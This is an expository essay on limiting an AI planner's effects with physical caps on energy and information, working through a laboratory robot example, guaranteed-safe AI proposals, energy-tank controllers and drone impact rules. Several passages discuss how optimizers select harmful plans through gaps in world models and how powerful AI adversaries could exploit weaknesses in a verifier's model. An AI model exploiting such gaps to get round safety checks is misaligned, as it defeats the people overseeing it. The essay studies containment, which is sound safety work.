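# Bounding an AI planner's effects through physical limits on energy and information flow

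## What does it mean to bound a planner's effects without modelling them?

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Planners route delivery vans and move robot arms, and newer AI systems also plan when they write code or send messages for a user. One way to make a planner safe is to check each plan, before it is carried out, against a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings. If the check produces a proof, or a reliable figure for the remaining risk, it gives a certificate, which is an assurance that the system stays within stated limits. However, the certificate covers only the surroundings as the model describes them, and any model leaves out parts of the real surroundings.

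Another approach is to limit the planner's effects without describing most of its surroundings. Engineers cap some coarse physical quantity where it leaves the planner, such as the energy its motors deliver or the number of bits it sends out, and rely on a law of physics or a mathematical theorem to limit what can follow. Similarly, a household fuse melts above a certain current whether the fault is in the toaster or the lamp, so the electrician who fits it doesn't need a model of either. This approach is attractive for an AI planner because the limit still holds where the world model is wrong. However, a limit low enough to exclude harm may also be too low for useful work.

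### Plans, checks and what the model leaves out

Suppose a planner in a laboratory moves a robot arm at a bench and sends text messages to the staff, and it has to dry forty glass vials and get them labelled before noon. Its world model covers the arm's joints, the temperature of the hot plate, and the positions of the glassware and each member of staff. The model treats a message as a request that somebody carries out about five minutes later. It does not include the flammable vapour drifting across the bench from an open bottle of solvent. It also leaves out how people actually react to messages. A technician who gets six urgent texts in ten minutes may hurry, skip a step or start ignoring the texts. The vapour and the technician's reactions are omitted variables, features of the real world that the model leaves out and that a plan may affect.

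The check establishes that M(p), the outcome of plan p according to the model M, lies in the set S of acceptable outcomes. The actual outcome at the bench is W(p, z), where W is the real world's response and z is everything the model omits. The proof applies to W(p, z) only if z makes no difference to safety. The proof cannot establish this, however long or careful it is, because it does not include z.

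*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, If Anyone Builds It, describes a proof, based on a computer's circuit diagram, that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. An attacker then rewrites the cells on either side of it very fast, and the electromagnetic disturbance flips the protected cell, although no instruction wrote to it. Security researchers call this attack Rowhammer. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who favours proofs, cites the same attack but concludes that the formal model should include the chip's electrodynamics. That would fix this omission but leave other gaps in the model.

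An optimizer, a program that compares many plans and keeps the one with the best score, makes the gap more dangerous than its size suggests. Suppose that one approved plan in a million does harm through the vapour. A planner that picked one approved plan at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing that harm, but a planner that compares ten million will come across about ten harmful ones, and will choose one of them if they score best. Harmful plans may well score best, because vials dry fastest with the hot plate at full power beside the open bottle, labels arrive soonest after a burst of urgent texts, and the model penalizes neither. Omohundro argues, without citing any experiment on planners, that weak models often suffice against a typical human adversary, but that powerful AI adversaries will look for weaknesses in the design model and try to exploit them. Selection can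 lead to harmful plans even when the planner isn't hostile.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a general statement of the checking approach. Their scheme has three parts. Besides the world model there is a safety specification, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces the certificate. An AI system counts as guaranteed safe if these parts together yield a quantitative safety guarantee and meet three conditions:

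- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates them conservatively.

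The laboratory's model falls short of full coverage in two places, the staff and the vapour. Overestimation can help with the staff. The model can allow a whole set of reactions to a text instead of predicting one, and the verifier must then clear the plan for every reaction in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour in general, since a model of people that is both accurate and readable may be out of reach. The drawback is that the ranges can become too wide, which Omohundro illustrates with a toy calculation. Let x be any number between 0 and 1, and use a simple interval method to find the range of x − x. The method treats the two occurrences of x as if they could differ, so it returns everything from −1 to 1, although the true answer is always 0. Such a range always contains the true answer, but if enough of these overestimates accumulate, every plan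 will fail verification. Widening a range also helps only with variables that somebody has thought to list, so it can't account for the vapour, which the model omits.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by building the model's unreliability into the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a plan of n steps that passes the check is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, this guarantee is only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, but 99 per cent if ε is one in a hundred thousand. The formula is sound, but the bound ε has to hold for the steps that the planner picks. An error rate measured in ordinary conditions does not transfer to a plan chosen from ten million, for the reason just given. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous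 plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but it would not follow that the verifier has one.

Even perfect physics would leave a gap, as they concede in a footnote, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law alone. The solvent bottle is a more ordinary example, since a chemist would understand it but the model doesn't include it.

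"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0, where assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data, to Level 4, where models are formally verified abstractions of physical law. Level 5 again has no world model, because the specification holds across all possible worlds. The paper suggests that this might suit a system's sensors, but that such rigour is unavailable for social phenomena. Level 5 is the closest to a coarse bound, which limits effects through one total, such as joules or bits, without a detailed model of the surroundings. Taken literally, "all possible worlds" includes one in which any keystroke burns down the building, so no useful planner is safe in all of them. A coarse bound covers only the worlds that obey a stated law, but these still include every arrangement of glassware in a lab and every mood of the technician.

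In the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas people usually care about outcomes. A cap applies to outputs, so a coarse bound uses a physical law, in place of a model, to connect the cap to outcomes.

### The argument in four premises

The joule is the unit of energy, and lifting a 100-gram apple by a metre takes about one joule. The watt is the unit for the rate of energy flow, and one watt is one joule per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so a message of n bits can single out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. A probability distribution, such as "70 per cent dry, 30 per cent rain", assigns a probability to every possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to one. A cap is an enforced maximum on a measured quantity, and a budget is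 a cap on a running total, such as joules per day.

The general argument then goes as follows.

1. An enforced cap limits some quantity that crosses the planner's boundary.
2. A law or theorem limits the change downstream in terms of that quantity, whatever the detailed dynamics of the surroundings.
3. The harm in question needs more change than that.
4. Useful plans fit under the cap.

Write q for the amount that crosses the boundary and C for the cap. Let the law guarantee that the change downstream is at most f(q), where f never falls as q grows, and let D be the smallest change that amounts to the harm. If the cap holds, and if f(C) is less than D, then

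change ≤ f(q) ≤ f(C) < D,

and the harm cannot occur. The proof takes one line and the world model M does not appear in it. The result holds wherever the law holds, whatever else anyone forgot.

If the laboratory caps the energy that the arm can deliver in one movement at 5 joules, a 2-kilogram steel block starting at rest on a level bench can reach at most the speed v at which ½ × 2 × v² = 5, or about 2.2 metres per second. This calculation requires no model of the arm's software, route or purpose, but its energy balance assumes that all the block's energy comes from the arm. The vapour holds chemical energy of its own, so a cap on the arm does not limit the heat of a fire that the arm starts. For the text messages, the natural quantity is bits, and the bound comes from counting possible messages instead of from a physical law. A 20-bit message can be any one of about a million, but this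 count does not determine whether one of them would upset the technician.

The argument therefore still requires some modelling. Somebody has to know D, express the harm in the same units as the law, and confirm that the law's conditions hold on this bench. Bruises and broken glass can be expressed fairly well in newtons and joules, but there is no obvious unit for the harm of misleading a technician. The argument does remove the need to simulate in detail how actions lead to harm, and so the need to foresee every route by which they could.

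The safety proof does not depend on the claim that useful plans fit under the cap. Without that claim, however, the ideal planner would be one that is switched off. The margin for a given harm is the smallest amount of the capped quantity that could cause the harm, divided by the amount that a useful plan needs. If a collision needs 50 joules to injure someone and the day's work needs 5 joules per movement, the margin is 10 and a suitable cap exists. If the margin is 1 or less, no suitable cap exists. The margin is an empirical number that differs for each harm and each quantity, and logic alone does not guarantee that it will be well above 1.

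### Where the idea comes from

The appeal to physical law comes from *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which argues that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or "do what is provably impossible". The paper proposes hardware that checks a proof before it acts, so that a drone or a DNA synthesizer would run only jobs that provably meet a formal specification. For software on such hardware, violating the specification would be as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine. In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described the aim as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

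No planner can violate the conservation of energy, but that alone rules out almost no harm, since an arsonist can burn down a building without violating it. We can rely on physical law to protect the laboratory only after showing that a particular harm is physically impossible given what the planner can put in. Some of Tegmark and Omohundro's proposals do limit what a system can put in. For instance, they suggest chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, so that whoever issues the tokens can throttle the AI. But this limits computation, and a short computation can still produce a harmful plan.

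Tegmark and Omohundro also make the stronger claim that safety without a proof is hopeless. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement true in every mathematical structure that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that a safety property with no proof must therefore fail somewhere, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find the place. This is reasonable for a fully specified computer with finitely many states. The argument is weaker for a laboratory, because the theorem guarantees a failure only in some structure that fits the axioms, and the real bench may not be that structure. A more important problem here is that the real bench may not fit the axioms at all. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a version of this problem when they list bounding the errors of any computational model of hardware among their open challenges.

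Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbol systems and never directly to the world. For example, engineers used a verification tool to show that the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, would not fail through its own bugs. This did not guarantee a safe landing, or even that the computer had no defective transistors. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other 80 per cent. He adds that the threats people fear most are the hardest to model. A leading 2022 simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. The human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and predicting a new virus's effect would mean simulating the body for years.

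Dickson's objection applies most strongly to broad promises, such as a proof that a DNA sequence will harm nobody. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrower goals, such as synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These goals are closer to properties of the machine's output, as is a cap on energy or information flow. A coarse bound therefore avoids much of the modelling that Dickson thinks impossible, along with the mass of data about initial conditions that such models would need. It does not avoid his last objection, that a proof is worthless if the actual machine differs from the one in the proof, as a current limiter with a soldered bypass would. He expects that only intensive, continuous physical inspection could show that the two match.

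Omohundro, replying to Dickson, agreed with most of the specific comments but rejected the conclusion. He argued that physicists have a complete formal account of everyday phenomena, valid at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts and away from extreme gravity, and that chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts. An AI could leave the theory's domain only by reaching higher energies or extreme gravity, and physicists can bound the time and energy this would take. This coarse bound helps keep the AI within the theory's domain, but it offers little protection against the open bottle, since solvent vapour burns well inside that domain.

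A commenter had objected that nobody can compute the future of a complex system. Omohundro's more useful reply was that simulation is only one way to prove things. For example, a mass m on a spring of stiffness k obeys m·a = −k·x, where x is the displacement and a the acceleration. Its total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the velocity. E changes at a rate of v(m·a + k·x), which is zero by the equation of motion, so E is constant. Since the kinetic term ½mv² cannot be negative, ½kx² cannot exceed E, which limits the displacement to √(2E/k). With 2 joules of energy and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the mass always stays within 20 centimetres of its resting point, and proving this doesn't require computing its position at any moment. The limit still holds if there is unmodelled friction, which only removes energy, but an unmodelled motor could add energy and invalidate it.

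The commenter still doubted that complex cognitive systems built from neural networks would allow such a neat simplification. This matters less than it seems for a coarse bound, because the bound only has to describe what comes out of the network.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on listing the threats directly. In August 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* listed projects including a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds bet 10,000 dollars against 1,000 that by the end of 2026 there would be no formally verified design for such a lock with at least three manufactured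 copies. The person who took the other side later put their own chance of winning below 10 per cent, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

Omohundro's proposed lock is a good example of bounding effects without modelling them. He would physically separate the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that no information about the right key reaches anyone at the keyhole. A designer who achieved that would not need to imagine every possible picking tool. But a lock is a small object with one job, which shows how far practice falls short of the ambition to bound a planner's effects.

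Caps on a robot's body appear most directly in Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025). Young starts from the premise that nobody can write down "harm" completely. He treats the true concept as a random variable O with entropy H(O), its uncertainty in bits, and argues that any specification I captures strictly less information about O than H(O). The standard inequality he cites gives only "no more than"; the strictness comes from his further assumption that the concept lies outside the specification. The theorem therefore mostly restates his premise, though the premise is reasonable. He concludes that designers should bound what a machine can do, using hardware limits on speed, force and operational reach that hold whatever state the software is in. He gives the example of a circuit breaker, which trips on current and cannot be persuaded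 not to.

Young presents this as a framework under development and leaves the quantitative model that would connect the layers to future work, including whether a limit on force can make the software's safety problem easier. None of these works assembles all four premises into a complete scheme. Tegmark and Omohundro invoke the law without deriving a limit on harm from a capped quantity. Young proposes the caps but does not say how many newtons or metres per second would exclude a given harm and still let the machine do its job.

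## What does a cap on energy guarantee?

Energy is the easiest quantity to cap, because conservation of energy relates what the arm puts in to what can come out. The laboratory bench and everything on it can be modelled as a system with one energy input and one output. The arm supplies the input by doing work on the system at a rate equal to force times velocity, so a gripper that pushes with 10 newtons at half a metre per second delivers 5 watts. The output is the energy that reaches the technician as a blow or a burn.

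Let E_in be the energy that the arm has delivered by some moment, and E_out the energy that has reached the technician. Let S₀ be the energy in the system at the start, S₁ the energy still there at the end, and Q the heat that has drained away harmlessly. Conservation of energy then gives

E_out = E_in + S₀ − S₁ − Q ≤ E_in + S₀,

since neither S₁ nor Q can be negative. The energy available to do damage is at most the energy injected plus the energy already stored. The result doesn't depend on where the glassware stands or how the arm moves, but it does assume that there is no third opening. The mains cable of the hot plate is one, and it needs a cap of its own.

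A 5-joule cap on the arm limits only E_in. If a 1-kilogram flask stands on a shelf 1.5 metres above the floor, S₀ includes about 15 joules that the arm never supplied, and the bound rises to about 20 joules.

### The dissipation inequality

The control theorist Jan Willems turned this bookkeeping into a general theory. Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, starts from a supply rate s, the rate at which some quantity flows into a system, and a storage V(x), a number that depends on the system's state x. The dissipation inequality requires that, between any two times t₁ and t₂,

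V(x(t₂)) − V(x(t₁)) ≤ ∫ s(t) dt, with the integral running from t₁ to t₂.

In words, the store can't grow by more than the supply, and friction or resistance accounts for any shortfall. Willems calls a system dissipative if it has a storage that satisfies this inequality and never falls below zero. In one of his examples, an electrical circuit, the storage is ½CU² + ½LI² for a capacitor C at voltage U and a coil L carrying current I. A 1-millifarad capacitor charged to 100 volts holds 5 joules, and nobody can draw more than that from it without first putting more in.

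The available storage of a state x is the largest net amount that anyone could ever extract from the system, starting from x:

V_av(x) = sup ( −∫ s(t) dt ),

where "sup" means the least upper bound over all possible courses of events. (Willems's formula also requires the system to end in equilibrium, a technical condition left out here.) For the bench, s is the power coming in from the arm minus the power reaching the technician, so the bound becomes E_out ≤ E_in + V_av(x). Rearranging the dissipation inequality shows that V_av(x) ≤ V(x) for every valid storage V. An engineer therefore doesn't have to compute the available storage exactly, because any valid storage function overestimates it, and an overestimate is safe.

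The choice of openings matters. If s included only the energy exchanged with the arm, a fire on the far side of the bench would burn the technician without affecting the available storage, because the fire returns no energy to the arm.

Willems also defined a counterpart, the required supply, which is the least net energy that can bring a system from rest to a given state. When the harm is a state of the surroundings, the required supply for that state is the threshold D of the general argument. For the steel block on the bench, D is its kinetic energy at the lowest speed that does harm.

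Willems gave a second definition that doesn't require a list of the system's states, which a planner's designers lack. He thought it awkward to assume such knowledge of an uncertain system. Under this definition, a system is dissipative if, for every possible history of supply and every starting time, the net energy drawn out afterwards stays below some finite number K. Any energy extracted beyond what went in must have been stored at the start. He proved that this definition is equivalent to the existence of a non-negative storage.

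The second definition is very general, but it only requires K to be finite. If the open solvent bottle on the bench holds a litre of ethanol, the bench satisfies the definition with a K of roughly 20 million joules, which makes a 5-joule cap irrelevant by comparison. Whether a small action could release that energy is a separate problem. The energy bound is informative only if someone can show that the available storage in the surroundings is small, which a cap on the arm cannot establish.

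### Why a passive robot is stable in unknown surroundings

A robot can also do harm by shaking. When a gripper touches an object, each pushes on the other, and the two form a feedback loop. If the loop is unstable, the motors add energy to small vibrations, which grow until a motor reaches its limit or something breaks.

Hogan's MIT lecture notes, *Interaction Stability*, give an example of an arm that is stable on its own but can become unstable when it picks something up. The arm has mass m, damping b and stiffness k, and its controller pushes harder the longer a position error persists, with strength G. The arm alone is stable if bk > Gm. Once it holds an object of mass M, stability requires bk > G(m + M), so every such controller has some load that destabilizes it. With m = 1 kilogram, b = 10, k = 100 and G = 200 in matching units, the arm is stable when empty or holding 3 kilograms,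 but a load above 4 kilograms sets off growing oscillations that tests with light glassware would not reveal.

The remedy is to make the robot passive, meaning that at its point of contact it can never give out more energy than it has taken in plus what it stored at the start. An environment is passive if it meets the same condition. In *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, Colgate and Hogan (1988) proved that, for linear systems with a single point of contact, a robot is stable in contact with every passive environment only if the robot is passive too.

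The converse, that passivity is enough for stability, follows from the energy balance. Any energy that leaves the robot enters the object, and vice versa, so the two can only exchange the energy they already have, while friction reduces it. The handbook chapter *Impedance and Interaction Control* also gives an informal proof based on timing. When a force shakes a passive linear system at a steady rhythm, the system's velocity leads or lags the force by at most a quarter of a cycle. Two such systems in a loop therefore shift the rhythm by at most half a cycle. Vibrations could build up only if the shift exceeded half a cycle, so they can't, however stiff or heavy either system is.

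The same reasoning shows why a robot that isn't passive is a hazard. At some frequency, its phase shift exceeds a quarter of a cycle. A pure spring or a pure mass adds another quarter, so the loop's total shift exceeds half a cycle, and some value of stiffness or mass will make the loop unstable. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot remains stable when attached to any mass between 0.1 and 10 kilograms, but a sufficiently stiff spring destabilizes it.

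Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, extended the result to nonlinear systems, using a slightly stronger condition on the robot. Suppose that an outside force f acts on the robot, the surroundings push back with force r, and the robot moves with velocity v. The condition is that the robot always absorbs some energy when it moves:

∫ (f − r)v dt ≥ ε ∫ v² dt, for some ε > 0.

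If the surroundings are passive and start with no stored energy, then ∫ rv dt ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities cancels r and gives ∫ fv dt ≥ ε ∫ v² dt. The square root of ∫ v² dt, written ‖v‖, measures the total size of the motion. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ‖v‖ ≤ ‖f‖/ε, so a limited disturbance causes only limited motion. Khong and van der Schaft also proved the converse: a robot that fails the condition has no such guarantee across all passive surroundings.

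This guarantee covers omitted variables. The proof's only assumption about the surroundings is that ∫ rv dt ≥ 0. Any assembly of masses, springs, dampers and rigid constraints satisfies that inequality, even if nobody has listed its parts or knows what they weigh.

The assumption that unknown surroundings are passive can fail. Khong and van der Schaft call it "not completely unreasonable", which is about the right level of confidence. A motorized conveyor belt isn't passive, and a technician who pulls on the arm can add energy.

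A stable robot can still do harm. The theorem holds for a robot of any stiffness, so it permits an arm that steadily crushes a hand. Hogan's proofs for controllers that imitate a spring also assume that the target position is fixed, but a planner keeps moving the target, and every move can add energy to the arm. Passivity rules out an endless supply of energy, but someone still has to set the limit in joules.

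### The energy tank, step by step

An energy tank is a way to set that number. It is a running count, kept in the robot's control software, of the joules the controller may still use. In *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness*, Huang, Gong and colleagues (2025) placed one between a learned policy (the program that chooses the robot's movements) and the robot's arm.

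At each time step the policy proposes a command. The software multiplies the commanded force by the gripper's current velocity and takes the absolute value, which gives the power p that the command would involve. If P is the power cap, E the energy left in the tank and Δt the length of a step, the software scales the command by the factor

γ = the smallest of 1, P/p and E/(pΔt).

It sends γ times the original command to the arm, subtracts γpΔt from the tank, and repeats.

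Suppose that the tank holds 5 joules, the power cap is 10 watts, each step lasts 0.01 seconds, and the policy keeps asking for 40 watts. (These figures are only an illustration, since Huang and colleagues' text states neither their tank's size nor their power cap.)

- The power cap allows 10/40 = 0.25 of the command.
- The budget would allow 5/(40 × 0.01) = 12.5 times the command, so it has no effect yet.
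- The factor is therefore 0.25. The arm receives a 10-watt command, and the step uses 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 joules, which leaves 4.9.

The same thing happens at every step until the tank is empty, after 50 steps (half a second). From then on, γ is zero, whatever command the policy outputs. Before then, the budget limits the command only if less than 0.1 joules remain. With 0.05 joules left, for example, γ would drop to 0.125 and that step would empty the tank.

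No step can use more energy than the tank holds, because γpΔt ≤ E, so the tank's level never falls below zero. The total used over any number of steps is the starting level minus the final level, so it is at most the starting level. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so this limit holds equally for a planner that is careful, broken or trying to hurt somebody.

The power cap limits how quickly the arm can spend its energy budget. Without it, the arm could stay within budget and still strike a sharp blow by spending all 5 joules in a single step, at 500 watts.

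In this design, the tank never refills. The software uses the absolute value of the power, so energy that the arm absorbs while slowing something down also drains the tank. This is safe but wasteful, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed budget can be conservative. The factor γ scales the whole command, including any part that would brake the arm, so the controller can neither drive nor brake the arm once the tank is empty. If the moving parts weigh 4 kilograms and are travelling at 1 metre per second when the tank runs out, they still carry 2 joules. That energy came from the budget, so the bound holds, but a real arm would need a separate brake.

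### What the tanks cost in practice

Huang and colleagues tested their tank on a seven-jointed arm with two tasks. In one, the arm pushed small boxes of 50 and 80 grams across a table. In the other, it slid a plastic rod by touch alone through a maze about a metre long, with corridors 5 to 6 centimetres wide. It had trained only in straight corridors. On the real maze, a policy that planned whole trajectories succeeded in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 60 per cent for a policy that chose a new velocity at every step.

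Both policies had the tank, so the 29-point gap between them doesn't measure how much the cap reduced performance. Huang and colleagues suggest, however, that the tank rarely had to interfere with the smooth trajectories but intervened often in the step-by-step policy, making it hesitant and inefficient. They also compared runs with and without a tank in simulated box pushing, where the trajectory policy with the tank reached a high success rate with the lowest power peaks.

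Their measurements also show that power on the real maze exceeded the cap 2.3 per cent of the time with the trajectory policy and 3.1 per cent with the other. The proof above concerns commanded power, calculated from the force the controller requests. The technician would feel the actual power at the wrist, which differs from commanded power because of friction, sticking and sensor noise. A designer who needs a hard limit of 10 watts should therefore set the software's cap lower.

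*Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2025) gives the better evidence on success lost to a cap. Its robot arm also explored a maze blindly. The arm's controller imitated a spring that pulled the gripper towards a target, and the policy chose both the target and the spring's stiffness. Stiffening the spring while the arm moves feeds energy into the motion, so the tank accounted for that energy. During training, an episode ended as soon as the policy broke a limit. Zhang and colleagues then tested each policy under the limits it had trained with, in 300 simulated runs.

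| Limits in training and testing | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| No energy limit | 100% |
| 8-joule budget | 99.3% |
| 4-joule budget | 91.3% |
| 8-joule budget and a 0.7-watt limit on flow | 62% |

With the 4-joule budget, 26 runs ended because the energy tank ran out, and these account for the entire loss. The flow limit caused a larger loss. Only 7 of those runs broke an energy limit, so most of the failures were runs that didn't reach the exit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a policy that became too cautious to explore. The figure of 62 per cent is rough because the three training runs behind it had a standard deviation of 40 points.

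In another experiment, a filter enforced the limits from outside by correcting each policy's commands to stay within a budget of 6 joules and a flow of 0.5 watts. With the filter, the policies trained with no energy limit, an 8-joule limit and a 4-joule limit all succeeded every time. Without it, the policy trained with no energy limit consistently broke the flow limit. These results suggest that most of the drop in success came from learning under the limits rather than obeying them.

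That is encouraging, but this tank restricts the arm less than the one Huang and colleagues used. When it is empty, the filter stops the spring from getting stiffer, but the arm continues with its current stiffness, so the 6 joules do not limit the total energy the arm delivers. On the real robot, with only three runs per policy, the policy trained without energy limits failed once by pressing too hard at a turn, although Zhang and colleagues report that the filter kept it passive. Neither experiment measures how much useful work a robot can still do under a strict cap on total energy in a real workplace.

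### Drones and direct injury

The energy bound works best against direct injury, where a moving machine hits a person. The machine carries the energy that does the damage, the harm can be measured in units of energy, and nobody needs to predict what the person will be doing there. Regulators already set such limits for small drones.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) sets two limits based on kinetic energy. A Category 2 drone must not cause an injury as severe as a rigid object would by transferring 11 foot-pounds (14.9 joules) of kinetic energy. For Category 3, the figure is 25 foot-pounds (33.9 joules). A 1-kilogram weight gains these energies by falling about 1.5 and 3.5 metres. In the European Union, the *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, published by the aviation safety agency EASA,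 requires that a class C1 drone either weigh less than 900 grams or transmit less than 80 joules to a human head when it strikes at terminal velocity, the steady speed at which air resistance balances its weight.

Both rules limit the energy that reaches the body rather than the energy the drone carries. A drone of just under 900 grams flying at the class's top speed of 19 metres per second carries about 162 joules, twice the EU's figure, but a frame that crumples or glances off delivers only part of that. At the maximum permitted height of 120 metres, the same drone also has over 1,000 joules of gravitational energy. A plain energy balance would have to count all of it, but the EU rule gets a much tighter limit by using terminal velocity, which accounts for the energy lost to air resistance during the fall. Calculating terminal velocity requires some knowledge of aerodynamics, but none of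 the drone's software or route.

The joule figures are more precise than the evidence behind them justifies. The highest is more than five times the lowest, partly because the rules measure different things and partly because each figure depends on a decision about how much risk is acceptable. The FAA allows the higher of its two energy limits in Category 3 because it also bans those flights over open-air gatherings and restricts them over other people. Its summary of the categories gives no injury rate for either figure. The current text of the rule, in eCFR's *Category 3 operations*, requires whoever certifies a drone to report any safety defect that would make it exceed "a low probability of fatality", but does not give a number for "low".

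The procedure for showing that a particular drone complies is firmer. The applicant must use a method that the FAA accepts, and Virginia Tech offers a method for collecting the injury data. The comparison with a rigid object lets a manufacturer get credit for soft materials, which a limit on mass and speed alone would not allow.

Even for direct injury, a single energy limit isn't enough. A spinning propeller can cut skin with very little energy, because its edge concentrates the force on a tiny area. The FAA therefore also bans exposed rotating parts that would lacerate skin, and the EU rule requires designers to avoid sharp edges where they can and to limit injury from propeller blades. The laboratory arm needs a similar rule in addition to its energy cap. Its limit of 5 joules per movement is about a third of the stricter American limit, which is reassuring if the gripper is padded and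 empty, but if the gripper is holding a broken vial, 5 joules could be enough for the edge to cut deeply.

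## What if a small input releases energy already stored in the surroundings?

The open bottle stores 20 million joules, so tightening the arm's 5-joule cap barely changes the energy bound. The cap protects the technician only if it is too low for the arm to release that energy.

A trigger is a small input that releases a much larger store of energy or sets off a much larger process. A spark in the vapour and a nudge to the 1-kilogram flask on the shelf are both triggers. If the flask has to slide 5 centimetres before it tips over the edge, and friction is 0.3 times its weight, the nudge takes about 0.15 joules (0.3 × 9.8 × 0.05) and the fall releases 15 joules.

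### Why the smallest trigger matters

The energy balance can account for triggers if someone lists the stores. Suppose each store i holds Sᵢ joules and releases them only once it receives at least τᵢ joules. The calculation starts with the cap C and adds the energy of every store whose trigger τᵢ is C or less. The new total may be enough to trigger other stores, so the calculation repeats this step until every remaining trigger exceeds the total. The final total is f(C).

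No more than f(C) joules can reach the technician. To see why, suppose that some store outside the total opened, and consider the first one to do so. At most f(C) joules were available to trigger it, but its trigger requires more than that, or the procedure would have included it. The proof assumes that nothing else adds energy at the wrong moment. A technician who brushes against the shelf could supply most of the 0.15 joules, and the arm could then supply the rest.

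This f never falls as C grows, as the general argument requires, but it can jump. Suppose the bottle holds acetone, which has about the same energy per litre as ethanol, and that its vapour needs slightly more than 1 millijoule (a thousandth of a joule) to ignite. With a cap of 1 millijoule, f(C) is also 1 millijoule. With a cap of 2 millijoules, f(C) is about 20 million joules, because the arm could ignite the vapour and the fire could then bring down the flask. A cap on total energy therefore gives a useful bound only if it is below the smallest input that can release a dangerous amount of stored energy.

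### How little energy starts a fire

The minimum ignition energy of a gas or vapour is the smallest spark energy that ignites it when mixed with air in the proportion that ignites most easily. Heating and Process' *MIE Minimum Ignition Energy*, a table compiled from published measurements, includes values for acetone, acetylene and aluminium dust. AboutMechanics' *What is minimum ignition energy*, a general reference page, gives the values for hydrogen, ethylene and methane. The last column below compares each value with the 4.9 joules needed to lift half a kilogram by one metre, a modest task for the arm.

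| Substance in air | Minimum ignition energy (millijoules) | 4.9 joules divided by this energy |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | about 0.02 | about 250,000 |
| Acetylene | about 0.02 | about 250,000 |
| Ethylene | 0.08 | about 61,000 |
| Methane | 0.3 | about 16,000 |
| Acetone | 1.15 | about 4,300 |
| Aluminium dust | 50 | about 100 |

Igniting acetone therefore takes only about 1/4,300 of the energy needed for the lift, so no cap on the arm's total energy can both allow the lift and rule out ignition.

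That comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. A spark ignites vapour because it releases its energy in a tiny volume over a very short time, whereas a lift spreads its energy over about a metre and a second. Almost none of the 4.9 joules would go into a spark. A cap on the energy of any single spark could therefore prevent ignition without stopping the arm from working.

The threshold is less exact than the table suggests. Bane and Shepherd (2009), in *Statistical Analysis of Electrostatic Spark Ignition*, describe tests with low-energy sparks in hydrogen mixtures used for aviation testing and in two mixtures of hexane and air. They favour treating ignition as probabilistic, because this fits the variability of engineering test data better than a single minimum energy does. A designer who relies on τ therefore has to set the cap some way below the published figure.

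Sparks are only one kind of trigger. According to a course text by Lundteigen at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, European rules on explosive atmospheres also cover pipes and rotating machinery whose surfaces could get hot enough to ignite the gas. A limit on spark energy doesn't limit the temperature of the laboratory's hot plate, so the plate needs a separate temperature limit.

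### Circuits that cannot ignite the gas around them

Chemical plants and mines have capped spark energy for decades, using a method called intrinsic safety. The international standard for it, IEC 60079-11 (*Explosive atmospheres*), covers equipment whose circuits are themselves "incapable of causing an explosion" in the surrounding gas. It also covers equipment outside the dangerous area that connects to those circuits, so an engineer can put the limiter in the next room and run only a restricted supply to the bench.

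A spark can release the energy stored in a circuit's capacitors and coils, ½CU² + ½LI². At 24 volts, a capacitor of about 70 nanofarads stores the 0.02 millijoules needed to ignite hydrogen. A 4-millihenry coil carrying 100 milliamps stores the same amount. These figures give only the rough scale, because a spark also draws current from the supply while it lasts. Designers therefore rely on spark tests and reference curves, and add a safety factor.

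A sensor that runs on 24 volts and 20 milliamps uses 0.48 joules every second, which is 24,000 times hydrogen's ignition energy. It can still be safe, because no single spark can release that much energy. This is why intrinsic safety suits sensors and other low-power instruments. The motors of a lifting arm usually need another kind of protection, such as a casing strong enough to contain an explosion.

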